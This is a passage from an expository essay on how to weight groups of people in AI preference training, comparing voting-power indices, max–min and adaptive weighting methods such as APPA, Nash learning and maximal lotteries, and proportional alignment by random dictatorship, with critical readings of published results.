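These results assume that every voter says yes with probability one half, independently of all the others. The assumption applies both to the people inside each group and to the groups themselves. Nobody believes it describes how people vote, but Penrose thought it closer to the truth than it looks, because a representative's future decisions are hard to predict. Banzhaf at first denied assuming anything about how likely the different combinations of votes were, although counting them all equally amounts to assuming they are equally likely. By 1968 he openly said that they were, in the absence of further information.

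Felsenthal and Machover defend the assumption as a deliberate choice to ignore preferences, alliances and diplomatic skill. They compare equal voting power under the rules to equality before the law, which people can have without equal success in court. This standard is reasonable for a constitution that must outlast current disputes, but it is less obviously right for a training run, where the developer can see how the groups have voted and whether the same ones keep agreeing.

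### When power follows weight

With many small voters, the gap between weight and power often closes. Suppose the other voters toss coins. Their total yes weight then roughly follows a bell curve centred on half their combined weight, with a standard deviation of ½√(Σw²). Voter a is pivotal if this total lands in the stretch of length wₐ just below the quota. If the quota is half of all the weight, the stretch lies at the top of the curve, which is nearly flat there. The chance is therefore about wₐ times the height of the peak:

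ψₐ ≈ wₐ · √(2/(π Σw²)).

Everything after wₐ is the same for all voters, so a voter with three times the weight has about three times the power. By the Penrose limit theorem, the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows without limit, provided the quota stays at half the total weight and each voter's share of the weight shrinks to zero. The approximation does not work for a game as small as the one with A, B and C. It gives 0.56 for A and 0.02 for C, but the true value for both is 0.5.

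Penrose only sketched a proof, and his conditions were not quite sufficient. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, give a counterexample with one voter of weight 1 and any number of voters of weight 2. If the number of heavier voters is odd, the light voter is a dummy, for much the same reason as Luxembourg. If it is even, the light voter has exactly as much power as each of the others. The ratio of the light voter's power to a heavier voter's therefore alternates between zero and one, however many heavier voters are added. Lindner and Machover prove the theorem for whole-number weights that take finitely many values, provided the weights that keep recurring have no common divisor greater than one.

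They regard such counterexamples as contrived, and real voting bodies mostly support this view. In the 27-member EU Council under the Treaty of Nice, each country's share of Banzhaf power was within 10% of its share of the weight. Under another set of rules for the same countries, with a quota closer to half, the two shares differed by less than 1%.

The theorem fails more seriously when the quota is well above half. The stretch below the quota then lies on the slope of the bell curve, where the height changes quickly, and heavy voters lose part of their advantage. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit for any quota. In one of its examples, two thirds of the voters have weight 1, one third have weight 2, and the quota is 80%. A voter with weight 2 then has only 1.66 times the power of a voter with weight 1, however many voters there are. As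 the quota approaches 100%, everyone's power becomes equal, because each voter is pivotal only when all the others vote yes (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019, *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*).

A few large voters among many small ones also break the pattern. Suppose one group has 30% of the weight, another has 20%, and a thousand small groups share the remaining half. If every group votes by coin toss, the small groups' yes votes almost always add up to close to 25% of the weight. The total is then above half if the 30% group votes yes and below half if it votes no, whatever the 20% group does. The largest group therefore decides virtually every vote, and its Banzhaf index is close to 100%.

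The Shapley–Shubik index divides power very differently in the same case, giving about 36% to the largest group, 16% to the next and 48% to the small groups together. When opinions move together, the small groups no longer cancel one another out and often decide the outcome themselves. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, noted such striking differences between the indices when there are many small voters. Here, assuming shared rather than independent coin tosses changes the groups' measured power far more than any plausible adjustment of the weights would.

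When many groups of comparable size settle labels by simple majority, the limit theorem holds, and weights proportional to population already give the groups power close to proportional to population. This view then largely agrees with the simplest view. The two differ when there are few groups, when one group is much larger than the rest, or when a decision needs a large majority.

### Working backwards from power to weights

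In those cases, a developer who wants a particular distribution of power must find weights that produce it. This is the inverse power problem. Given a quota q and a target share tᵢ for each group, the task is to choose the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ |tᵢ − βᵢ(w, q)|.

The targets might be proportional to population or to its square root. One can also pose the problem with the Shapley–Shubik index or with de Raaij and colleagues' adaptive variant, in which voters vote yes with a probability equal to the quota.

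A search for the best weights must calculate power many times. Exact calculation is intractable in general, but it is fast when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) describes the usual method and a faster version of it. To find voter i's power, the usual method multiplies together a factor (1 + x^w) for every other voter, where w is that voter's weight. In the expanded product, the coefficient of x^k is the number of sets with total weight k. Adding up the coefficients from x^(q−wᵢ) to x^(q−1) counts the sets for which i is pivotal. For Luxembourg the product is (1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)², which contains only even powers, so the coefficient of x¹¹ is zero.

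A harder limit is that power, unlike weight, cannot vary continuously, because many different lists of weights produce the same winning coalitions and so the same power. Boratyn and colleagues report that, with quotas above half and if one ignores which voter holds which position, there are only five distinct games for three voters, 14 for four, 62 for five, 566 for six and 11,971 for seven. With few groups, every achievable distribution of power may be far from the target.

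For A, B and C, suppose the target is 49%, 49% and 2%. These are the five games, with A in the strongest position:

| What it takes to pass | Power of A, B and C | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.02 |
| A and B together | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.04 |
| A and at least one other | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.58 |
| Any two groups | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.63 |
| All three groups | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.63 |

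The closest match makes C, the smallest group, a dummy with no voting power, because every alternative would give it at least ten times its share. Following the standard therefore produces the outcome it was meant to prevent, in which a group holds a weight that gives it no power.

The developer can avoid this by adding chance to the rule. When A and B agree, their choice becomes the label. When they disagree, C decides one in 25 of those comparisons, and a coin toss decides the rest. If all three groups vote independently, C then has about 4% as much influence over the labels as A or B, which is almost exactly the ratio of 2 to 49.

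## The view that weights should move until every group is equally well served

Giving C about 4% as much influence over the labels as A or B may be a fair division of power, but it doesn't guarantee C's members a model they like. C loses whenever A and B agree against it, and that may happen on most of the questions its members care about. Another view therefore judges weights by how satisfied each group is with the finished model, which can serve a group well or badly whatever its weight. On this view, weights are only a means of serving people, so the developer should adjust them until the model serves every group equally well, starting with the group it serves worst.

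This view responds to the objection that training on averaged preferences neglects some groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single averaged objective systematically under-aligns models with minority groups, and that corrections after deployment do not fix the cause.

### From the worst-served group to adaptive weights

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took a rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice that the lowest utility in society should be as high as possible. Their method fits one reward model per group. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy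 on that group's reward alone.

They also showed how a single reward model fails a minority group. With equal numbers of simulated raters from two groups, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it correctly predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, the latter worse than chance.

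The evidence that the max–min rule fixes this is weaker. In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with the rule beat its starting version in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's tastes and 60% judged by the other's. A model trained on ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. But the max–min model learned from equal numbers of raters, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers, which won 56% and 52%. With 50 test prompts, the second group's advantage over that model is about four prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also questions whether the method stays fair when a minority supplies very little data, and proposes learning from the traits that groups share.

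In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) move the weights gradually. Each time their version of DPO trains on one of a group's comparisons, it multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. A correction for how much data each group has stops large groups from gaining weight just because their comparisons come up more often.

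Mathematically, this is a game in which one player chooses the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the weights to raise it. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium for simple policies, such as a language model in which training changes only the last layer. The equilibrium policy is also optimal for some fixed set of weights. Protecting the worst-served group is therefore compatible with a weighted sum, but the developer can find the right weights only by training.

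They tested the method on a two-billion-parameter model with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Two countries that the model served badly at first gained weight during training, and the worst-served country ended with higher accuracy than under ordinary training. But the prompts included the country, so the model could answer differently for Japan and Nigeria. The experiment shows that moving weights can direct training to neglected groups, but it doesn't show how well this works when groups disagree and the model must give them all the same answer.

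Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, supplied the formula that later work adapted. Their alpha aggregation combines the rewards of N people or groups as

R = (1/α) · log[(1/N) · Σᵢ exp(α · rᵢ)].

At α = 0, R becomes the plain average of the rewards. As α falls toward minus infinity, R approaches the lowest reward, and as α rises, R approaches the highest. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, R is 0.57 at α = −10, 0.70 at α = 0 and 0.83 at α = 10. The developer picks one α before training and keeps it.

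### How APPA sets the weights

APPA, which Srewa and colleagues published in April 2026, gives each group its own α and recalculates it at every training step. As in their earlier federated system, each group scores the model's answers to survey questions. In APPA, the score is a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely the answers match *PluralLLM*'s prediction of the group's own answers. The model either gives a probability for each option or ranks the options. On questions with an ordered scale, the reward depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the group's. If everyone in a group would say "strongly agree" on a five-point scale and the model puts all its probability on "agree", the reward is 0.75.

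The server keeps a running average of each group's rewards. If r̄ is the group's average reward in the latest batch, then

h(new) = 0.8 · h(old) + 0.2 · r̄.

A group with a running average of 0.9 that gets 0.7 in the next batch drops to 0.86, so one bad batch doesn't change its weight much. The weights come from a reversed softmax, a formula that turns low scores into large shares:

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k)/T), with T = 0.1.

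The temperature T sets how sharply weights respond to gaps. At T = 0.1, two groups with past scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have numerators of e¹ and e², which give weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. A gap of 0.1 always gives the worse-served group 2.7 times the weight of the other, however long the gap lasts. In Ramesh and colleagues' method, the ratio keeps growing for as long as one group has higher losses. APPA can therefore settle with one group still worse served than another.

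The server then merges the groups' rewards for each response:

R = log[(1/N) · Σ_g exp(α_g · r_g)].

APPA uses this formula only while the groups' rewards differ noticeably. It calculates the fairness index from *PluralLLM* on each question, using the groups' rewards, and averages the index over the batch. If the result is 0.99 or above, the server switches to the plain average. An index of 0.99 on a question means the standard deviation of the groups' rewards is about 10% of their mean.

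### The effective weights

The α_g are nominal weights. The effective weight is how much R rises when group g's reward rises slightly, which is the derivative

w_g = α_g · exp(α_g · r_g) / Σ_k exp(α_k · r_k).

Srewa and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix but give no numerical example. Suppose two groups have nominal weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and assign rewards of 0.5 and 0.7 to the same response. The exponentials are 1.49 and 1.15, so the effective weights are 0.8 × 1.49/2.64 ≈ 0.45 and 0.2 × 1.15/2.64 ≈ 0.09. They add up to 0.54 instead of one, but this matters little because the server rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread before updating the policy. The ratio between the effective weights matters more, and it is about 5.2 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the nominal weights.

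The formula can also give a more unequal response a higher reward, which works against the method's purpose. Park and colleagues list the Pigou–Dalton principle among the properties of their rule. Under this principle, shifting reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, should not lower the total. The principle holds when α is zero or negative, but APPA's weights are all positive. With two groups weighted 0.5 each, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give R = 0.270, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give R = 0.250. Badly served groups get help only from the changes in α_g between steps. With many groups, each α_g is small, so R behaves like a weighted average and this effect almost vanishes.

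### Tests of adaptive weighting

Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with the plain average and the minimum rule on models with 0.6, two and three billion parameters. In the Pew surveys the groups were countries. In OpinionQA, a collection of US surveys, they were demographic categories such as Protestants, Southerners and people earning over $100,000. These are the results for the largest model, Llama:

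| Test | Rule | Average score | Worst group | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, probabilities | Average | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.969 |
| | Minimum | 0.826 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| | APPA | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Pew, ranking | Average | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.853 |
| | Minimum | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.845 |
| | APPA | 0.536 | 0.487 | 0.882 |
| OpinionQA, probabilities | Average | 0.859 | 0.824 | 0.965 |
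| | Minimum | 0.856 | 0.811 | 0.994 |
| | APPA | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.994 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | Average | 0.475 | 0.270 | 0.650 |
| | Minimum | 0.434 | 0.294 | 0.679 |
| | APPA | 0.499 | 0.285 | 0.721 |

On the Pew surveys, APPA had the best average and worst-group scores for all three models. On OpinionQA, the minimum rule sometimes did better. It gave the worst-served group a higher ranking score with Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and with the smallest model, Qwen (0.237 against 0.230). On the probability task, Qwen's average score was 0.823 under the minimum rule and 0.780 under APPA. Srewa and colleagues suggest that adaptive weights can't steer a model this small because it responds too weakly to the reward.

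APPA's headline result is a gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group over plain averaging. It comes from the two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the Pew ranking task, where the worst-group score was 0.461 under APPA and 0.359 under averaging. The model scored 0.434 before any of this training, so much of the 28% gain reflects the drop in score under averaging.

Also, the weights probably did not produce all of the gains on the Pew surveys. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma's worst-served country scored 0.779 on the probability task and the average country scored 0.786. If the rewards in training were similar, the worst-served country got only about 7% more weight than an average one. With weights this close to equal, APPA is almost the same as plain averaging, and above an index of 0.99 it is exactly the same. Yet the averaging run ended with an index of 0.970 and the APPA run with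 0.999. The tables give one figure per setting without error bars, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

OpinionQA is the better test because the gaps between groups were wide enough to give Gemma's worst-served group about 3.4 times the weight of an average group. Gemma's worst-group score on the probability task was 0.842 under APPA, 0.828 under the minimum rule and 0.823 under averaging.

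An earlier version of the rule did less well. In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues compared minimum, maximum, average and adaptive aggregation on Gemma and the Pew surveys, with a fairness threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.99. They recommended adaptive weights with either of two rewards for matching probabilities, Wasserstein and cosine. But the model's fairness indices for these rewards were already 0.98 and 0.97 before reinforcement learning, so the adaptive rule probably used the plain average throughout. Under the Wasserstein reward, the adaptive and average rules ended with the same worst-group score on a measure of rank agreement, 0.21. The minimum rule reached 0.34, and the maximum rule, which follows the group with the highest reward, reached 0.43.

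On the ranking task with the Borda reward, the adaptive rule had a higher average score than plain averaging (0.61 against 0.58) but a lower worst-group score (0.45 against 0.47), even though it is meant to help the worst-served groups. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that groups may agree relatively easily on the Pew data, and that data with sharper conflicts would be a harder test.

In both studies, satisfaction means agreement with *PluralLLM*'s prediction of a group's survey answers. Nobody asked members of the groups how well the trained models served them.

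### Equal service can be bad service

A fairness index of 1 means that groups get the same reward, but that reward may be low. Two groups with rewards of 0.2 each have an index of 1, while two groups with 0.9 and 0.7 have an index of 0.985. At a threshold of 0.99, APPA treats the first pair as fair and keeps adjusting the weights for the second.

This is a version of the levelling-down objection from moral philosophy, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies to machine learning. Someone who cares only about equality has to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where people do well to different degrees. Something similar happened with Qwen on the Pew probability task. Plain averaging made the model fairer by the index, which rose from 0.939 for the untrained model to 0.969, but the average score across countries fell from 0.730 to 0.726 and the worst-group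 score fell from 0.723 to 0.706.

Defenders can reply that the index only measures the spread and that no one has to train on it. The max–min rule ranks 0.9 and 0.7 above 0.2 and 0.2 because it compares the lowest rewards, and APPA's aggregate rises whenever any group's reward rises. The reply succeeds, but it changes the view's goal from equality to serving the worst-served group as well as possible. Equality then matters only when it helps to do that, and the index is useful only alongside the average and worst-group scores.

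### Groups that are hard to please

A group can have a low reward without being neglected. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to 13 demographic groups and found that the same training budget improved the match with some groups' opinions more than with others'. If extra weight does little for a group, the max–min rule may sacrifice much of the other groups' rewards for a small gain. For example, it ranks rewards of 0.52 and 0.60 above rewards of 0.50 and 0.90. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the rule can be too conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average. APPA never reduces a group's weight to zero, but past scores of 0.5 and 0.9 still give the lower-scoring group 98% of the weight.

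Harsh marking has the same effect. With fixed weights, a group that lowers all its scores by 0.2 changes nothing, because training depends on the differences between responses' scores. With APPA's formula, the same change multiplies the group's weight relative to others by e², or about 7.4, so a group could gain influence by understating its satisfaction. This could not happen in APPA's own tests, because a common formula calculated every reward. MaxMin-RLHF is more exposed, because its reward models learn from pairwise choices, which leave the zero point of each group's scale arbitrary. Those zero points may affect which group has the lowest reward.

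Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids arbitrary zeros by comparing losses, but it can keep shifting weight toward a group whose members disagree with each other, even after the model has fitted that group's judgments as well as any model could. If the members split evenly between two answers, no model can get the average loss on their comparisons below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while the loss for a group whose members all agree can approach zero.

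A natural reply is to compare each group's result with the best it could get. Chakraborty and colleagues define an "alignment gap" as the difference between a group's result under the shared model and its result under a model trained for that group alone. Suppose one group scores 0.50 and could reach at most 0.55, while another scores 0.70 and could reach 0.95. By this measure, the second group has the stronger claim to more weight, despite its higher score. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also compares each group with its own best feasible outcome, and separately measures how far that outcome falls short of what individual members want most. The shortfall is zero if all members share a favourite that the model can give.

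This accounts for harsh marking and disagreement within a group, but it requires estimating a separate best model for every group. Gaps also still depend on each group's scale, since a group that spreads its scores twice as widely has gaps twice as large. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm chooses which group to help by raw reward instead, and the alignment gap is used only to analyse ordinary training.

### Equal standing for groups of unequal size

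APPA's weights don't depend on population. In the Pew tests, India and Canada each count as one group, both in the weights and in the average scores. In OpinionQA the categories overlap, so a white Protestant man in the South belongs to at least four groups. The model's fit with his views affects the scores of all four. The results therefore can't show whether adaptive weighting serves the average person better than population weights would.

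Defenders may say that bad service is just as bad when few people receive it. This is persuasive when the model can serve a small group better without serving others much worse, as when some users want shorter answers and the rest don't mind. It is less persuasive when groups want incompatible things. Suppose A and B want one answer, C wants another, and each group's reward is the probability of the answer it wants. Making the lowest reward as high as possible means giving each answer half the time, so C gets the answer it wants half the time even though it has only 2% of the people.

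A developer could soften this by multiplying each group's term in the reversed softmax by its population. A and B would then each start with 24.5 times C's weight, and C's weight would equal either of theirs only if its past score fell 0.32 below that group's.

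## The view that each group should get its share of the model's behaviour

On the distributional view, a group's weight is its share of the model's behaviour, so a group with 30% of the people should see its preferred response about 30% of the time. Group C has 2% of the people, so giving its answer half the time greatly overrepresents it.

The case for this view starts with near-ties. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses, one preferred by slightly more than half of people and the other by slightly less. If the split is 51% to 49%, the reward model scores the first response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward gives that response every time, so the 49% never get the one they prefer. If 2% of people then change sides, the policy gives the second response every time instead.

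### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, replaces reward maximisation with a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat on average. In the near-tie, a policy that always gives the response 51% prefer is such an equilibrium, so the larger side again determines every response.

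Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning computes a voting rule known as a maximal lottery. Let M(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A distribution π over responses is a maximal lottery if

Σₐ Σ_b π(a) · M(a, b) · π′(b) ≥ 0 for every other distribution π′.

If one response beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, it is the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability.

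Standard RLHF doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner. In one of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' examples, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. These are the results under three rules:

| Rule | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a strong push toward reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
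| In proportion to first choices | 40% | 60% | 0% |

RLHF picks red because it follows the Borda count, in which red has seven pairwise wins, blue has six and green has two. If green is not an option, RLHF picks blue, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the first two rows by training copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,048 simulated comparisons. They note that RLHF gives such one-sided results only when the penalty for moving away from the base policy is negligible.

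Maximal lotteries randomise when majority preferences form a cycle. When equal numbers of simulated people ranked the colours (red, blue, green), (blue, green, red) and (green, red, blue), the Nash-trained model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one. But the probabilities depend on the size of the majority between each pair of colours, so they need not match the groups' shares of the population. If the same three groups had 45%, 30% and 25% of the people, the maximal lottery would name red 50% of the time, blue 10% and green 40%. The 30% group would see its favourite, blue, a quarter as often as the 25% group would see green.

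### Random dictatorship and proportional alignment

The rule that gives exact proportions is random dictatorship. It draws one person at random and gives the response that person likes best. If w_k is the share of people whose first choice is response y_k, then

π(y_k) = w_k.

A developer who has assigned weights to countries can use the same rule by drawing a country with probability equal to its weight, then drawing a person from that country.

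Kim and colleagues relax this into a standard called α-population-proportional alignment. A rule meets it if, for every response that is somebody's first choice,

π(y_k) / w_k ≥ α.

With α = 1 the shares match exactly, and with α = 0.5 every group gets at least half of its share. A group here is everyone with the same first choice, so a country whose people split 60 to 40 between two first choices is divided between two groups. The standard also ignores what people would accept as a second choice.

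Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives no share to anyone whose first choice is different, so its α is zero.

### What pairwise comparisons hide

Random dictatorship needs to know people's first choices, and the comparisons used in preference training don't fully reveal them. Kim and colleagues give an example with two populations, which rank responses X, Y and Z as follows:

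| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Y, X, Z | 1/3 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 1/3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z and two thirds prefer Y to Z, so the pooled comparisons are identical. But Y is the first choice of a third of the people in one population and of nobody in the other. A method that uses only these percentages therefore cannot give Y its correct share in both.

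The comparisons do set an upper limit. If 30% of people rank a response first, at least 30% must prefer it to any particular rival. A response's share of first choices therefore can't exceed its worst head-to-head result:

w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i is the smallest share of people who prefer y_i to any one rival.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm treats these limits as if they were the shares and rescales them to sum to one:

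π(y_i) = u_i / Σⱼ uⱼ.

For X, Y and Z the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the model gives X half the time and Y and Z a quarter of the time each. In both populations, the worst-served group gets three quarters of its share. In general, every group gets at least 1/Σⱼ uⱼ of its share, and a developer can compute this guarantee from the comparisons alone.

With two responses, the limits equal the true shares and the result is exactly proportional. With many responses, the guarantee can be weak. Suppose every pair of responses splits people evenly, so the algorithm gives each of the M responses a probability of 1/M. This even split can occur when half the people rank the same response first and the other half rank it last. The first half would then get only 2/M of their share, which is a tenth if there are 20 responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise data can guarantee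 a larger fraction.

The algorithm also has a setting, s, that moves it from proportionality toward majority rule:

π(y_i) ∝ u_i · exp(s · u_i).

Kim and colleagues write s as β, but this β is not the optimisation strength of RLHF. At s = 0, the split of 51 to 49 is unchanged. At s = 10 the larger side gets 56% of the responses, and at s = 100 it gets 88%. As s grows without limit, the model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one.

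### How close trained models come

Kim and colleagues first tested the proportional algorithm without a language model, on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer each method's choice to a random film (the win rate) and the value of α for the worst-served group. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, both with an α of zero. At s = 0, the proportional algorithm had a win rate of 59.9% and an α of 0.49. Raising s eventually brought its win rate up to that of RLHF and its α down to zero.

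The results with a language model are much weaker. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to name a favourite colour out of ten, using 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. With the proportional method at s = 0, the model's α was 0.088, compared with 0.000 for DPO. On this measure, the proportional method did worse than a model that ignored people's preferences and named all ten colours equally often, which would have an α of at least 0.1 because no colour can be the first choice of more than 100% of people.

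In another test, two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population, wanted different kinds of answers to 52,000 prompts. With only two kinds of answer, α should in theory reach 1. It reached 0.14 when the groups were primary-school pupils and PhD students (0.13 with DPO), and 0.50 when one group wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones (0.38 with DPO). Another language model judged which group each answer suited, which Kim and colleagues say added noise. Even so, the formula is currently much more proportional than the models trained with it.

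A more direct approach is to collect people's favourite answers instead of comparisons, and train the model to give each answer as often as people choose it. Jo (2026) did this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. On multiple-choice survey questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match.

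Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. On new questions, training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers by 0.07, to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For about a fifth of these questions, the model produced none of the answers people had given. The training also made the model worse at creative tasks.

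Matching the overall frequencies may not be enough either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can match them while systematically misrepresenting particular groups. For example, it might favour car-free streets in 30% of its answers but give reasons that none of their supporters hold.

### One model with the impact of many

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a single model can have the same effect on each person's welfare as random dictatorship. Random dictatorship would otherwise seem to require a separate model for every person, with one drawn by lot for each question.

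In their framework, the model chooses between two options that differ in measurable features, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. For question z, let d_z be the list of differences between the first option's features and the second's, and let p_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

ψ = the average over all questions of (p_z − ½) · d_z.

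The impact is a list with one number per feature, and it records how far the model's choices lean toward each feature compared with tossing a coin. If θₙ lists how much person n values each feature, that person's welfare, compared with coin tosses, is

Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

which means multiplying each entry of ψ by the value the person places on that feature and adding up the results.

Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and there are two questions, each with options A and B. On the first question, A has one point more detail and one point less warmth than B, and the model picks A 80% of the time. This contributes 0.3 × (1, −1) = (0.3, −0.3). On the second, A is two points warmer and the model picks it 60% of the time, which contributes 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2). The impact is the average of the two contributions, (0.15, −0.05). A person who values detail at 2 and warmth at 1 gains 0.25, while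 a person who values only warmth, at 3, loses 0.15.

Welfare depends on the model only through its impact, ψ, and is linear in ψ. A lottery over several models therefore gives everyone the same expected welfare as a single model whose impact equals the lottery's average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model nearly always exists. The possible impacts form a convex set, so any average of them is also in the set. With the right parameters, a single model can achieve any impact strictly inside the set and come as close as desired to any impact on the edge. The random dictatorship's impact is the weighted average of people's favourite impacts, so one model can reproduce it.

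The match is only in average welfare, so a group with 30% of the weight may get its preferred answer more than 30% of the time on some questions and less on others. The result therefore falls somewhat short of giving each group its share of the model's behaviour, as this view requires.

In this framework, ordinary training on pooled comparisons has the same impact as drawing a rater at random for each question and following their choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model picks each option with the probability that Bradley–Terry training predicts, so a 51–49 split stays close to 51–49. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that RLHF gives the larger side everything, because their model goes on to maximise the reward.

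Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the impact of several rules from people's recorded choices in four areas, without training a language model. For preferences between chatbot responses, they used data from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Some annotators were worse off than they would have been with coin tosses under all three main rules: maximising total welfare, pooled training and random dictatorship. The annotators often wanted opposite things, such as more of a feature or less of it.

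Wojtowicz and colleagues also used a dataset from 412 Food Rescue, a food charity. Nineteen people involved with the charity each chose 45 times which of two recipients should get a donation. They mostly agreed on which features should count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much each should count. Across all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable total welfare. It also spread welfare more evenly than the other two rules when people's choices were close to deterministic.

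### Exact influence, but no compromise

Random dictatorship makes influence proportional to weight. If everyone in a group with weight w switches to a different first choice, exactly w of the probability moves to that choice. A, B and C therefore have influence in the ratio 49:49:2, whether or not A and B agree. Because there is no quota, C can't end up with no influence or with as much as A. Measuring influence this way also doesn't require assuming that anyone votes by coin toss. Random dictatorship also gives people little reason to misreport what they want.

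Random dictatorship is much worse at finding compromises. Suppose half of users want very short answers and half want very long ones. Each side rates its favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0, and a medium answer at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives short and long answers half the time each, so everyone's average rating is 0.5. It never gives the medium answer, because that is nobody's first choice, whereas a weighted sum of rewards would always choose it.

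Kim and colleagues' algorithm does somewhat better in this case, but only because the data don't show people's first choices. Users split evenly on every pair of answers, so the algorithm gives each answer a third of the probability, and the average rating rises to 0.63.

Counting only first choices also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose one user in a hundred has a severe food allergy and needs recipes to include warnings, while the others slightly prefer recipes without them. A proportional model includes the warning one time in a hundred. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any random dictatorship, some sets of preferences reduce total welfare to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The losses are worst when a small group cares a great deal and the majority mildly prefers the opposite, a pattern that was not present in their four datasets.

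One proposed remedy is to maximise total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor. The solution is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which person n's weight rises from wₙ to wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. On Community Alignment, floors protected the people who would have been harmed but reduced average welfare, and most of the reduction came from protecting a few people. A developer who adopts floors partly accepts the view that weights should depend on satisfaction.

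### Answers that should not get a share

Some preferences should have no share of the model's behaviour. If 5% of raters want a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a proportional model will explain it one time in twenty. Anyone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the instructions at least once, and asking 100 times makes it almost certain. The same applies to factual beliefs. If 5% of people believe that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, telling one patient in twenty that it is safe is not a worthwhile way to represent those people's belief.

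The softmax setting does not help here, because it reduces the share of every minority preference, including reasonable ones. Defenders of the view would do better to limit proportionality to acceptable answers. The model would never explain how to make a nerve agent, but it would still divide its answers on car-free streets in proportion to public opinion. This keeps most of the view's appeal. But somebody must still decide which answers are acceptable, and drawing lots between groups to decide this would bring back the original problem.

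### Separate models for each group

A more radical position is that groups, or even individuals, should not have to share a model's behaviour. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with careful caveats. Training on the average produces a direct model that suits the 40% badly. A proportional model would add caveats 40% of the time regardless of who was asking, so both groups would sometimes get answers they didn't want. Personalised models can give all users the kind of answer they want.

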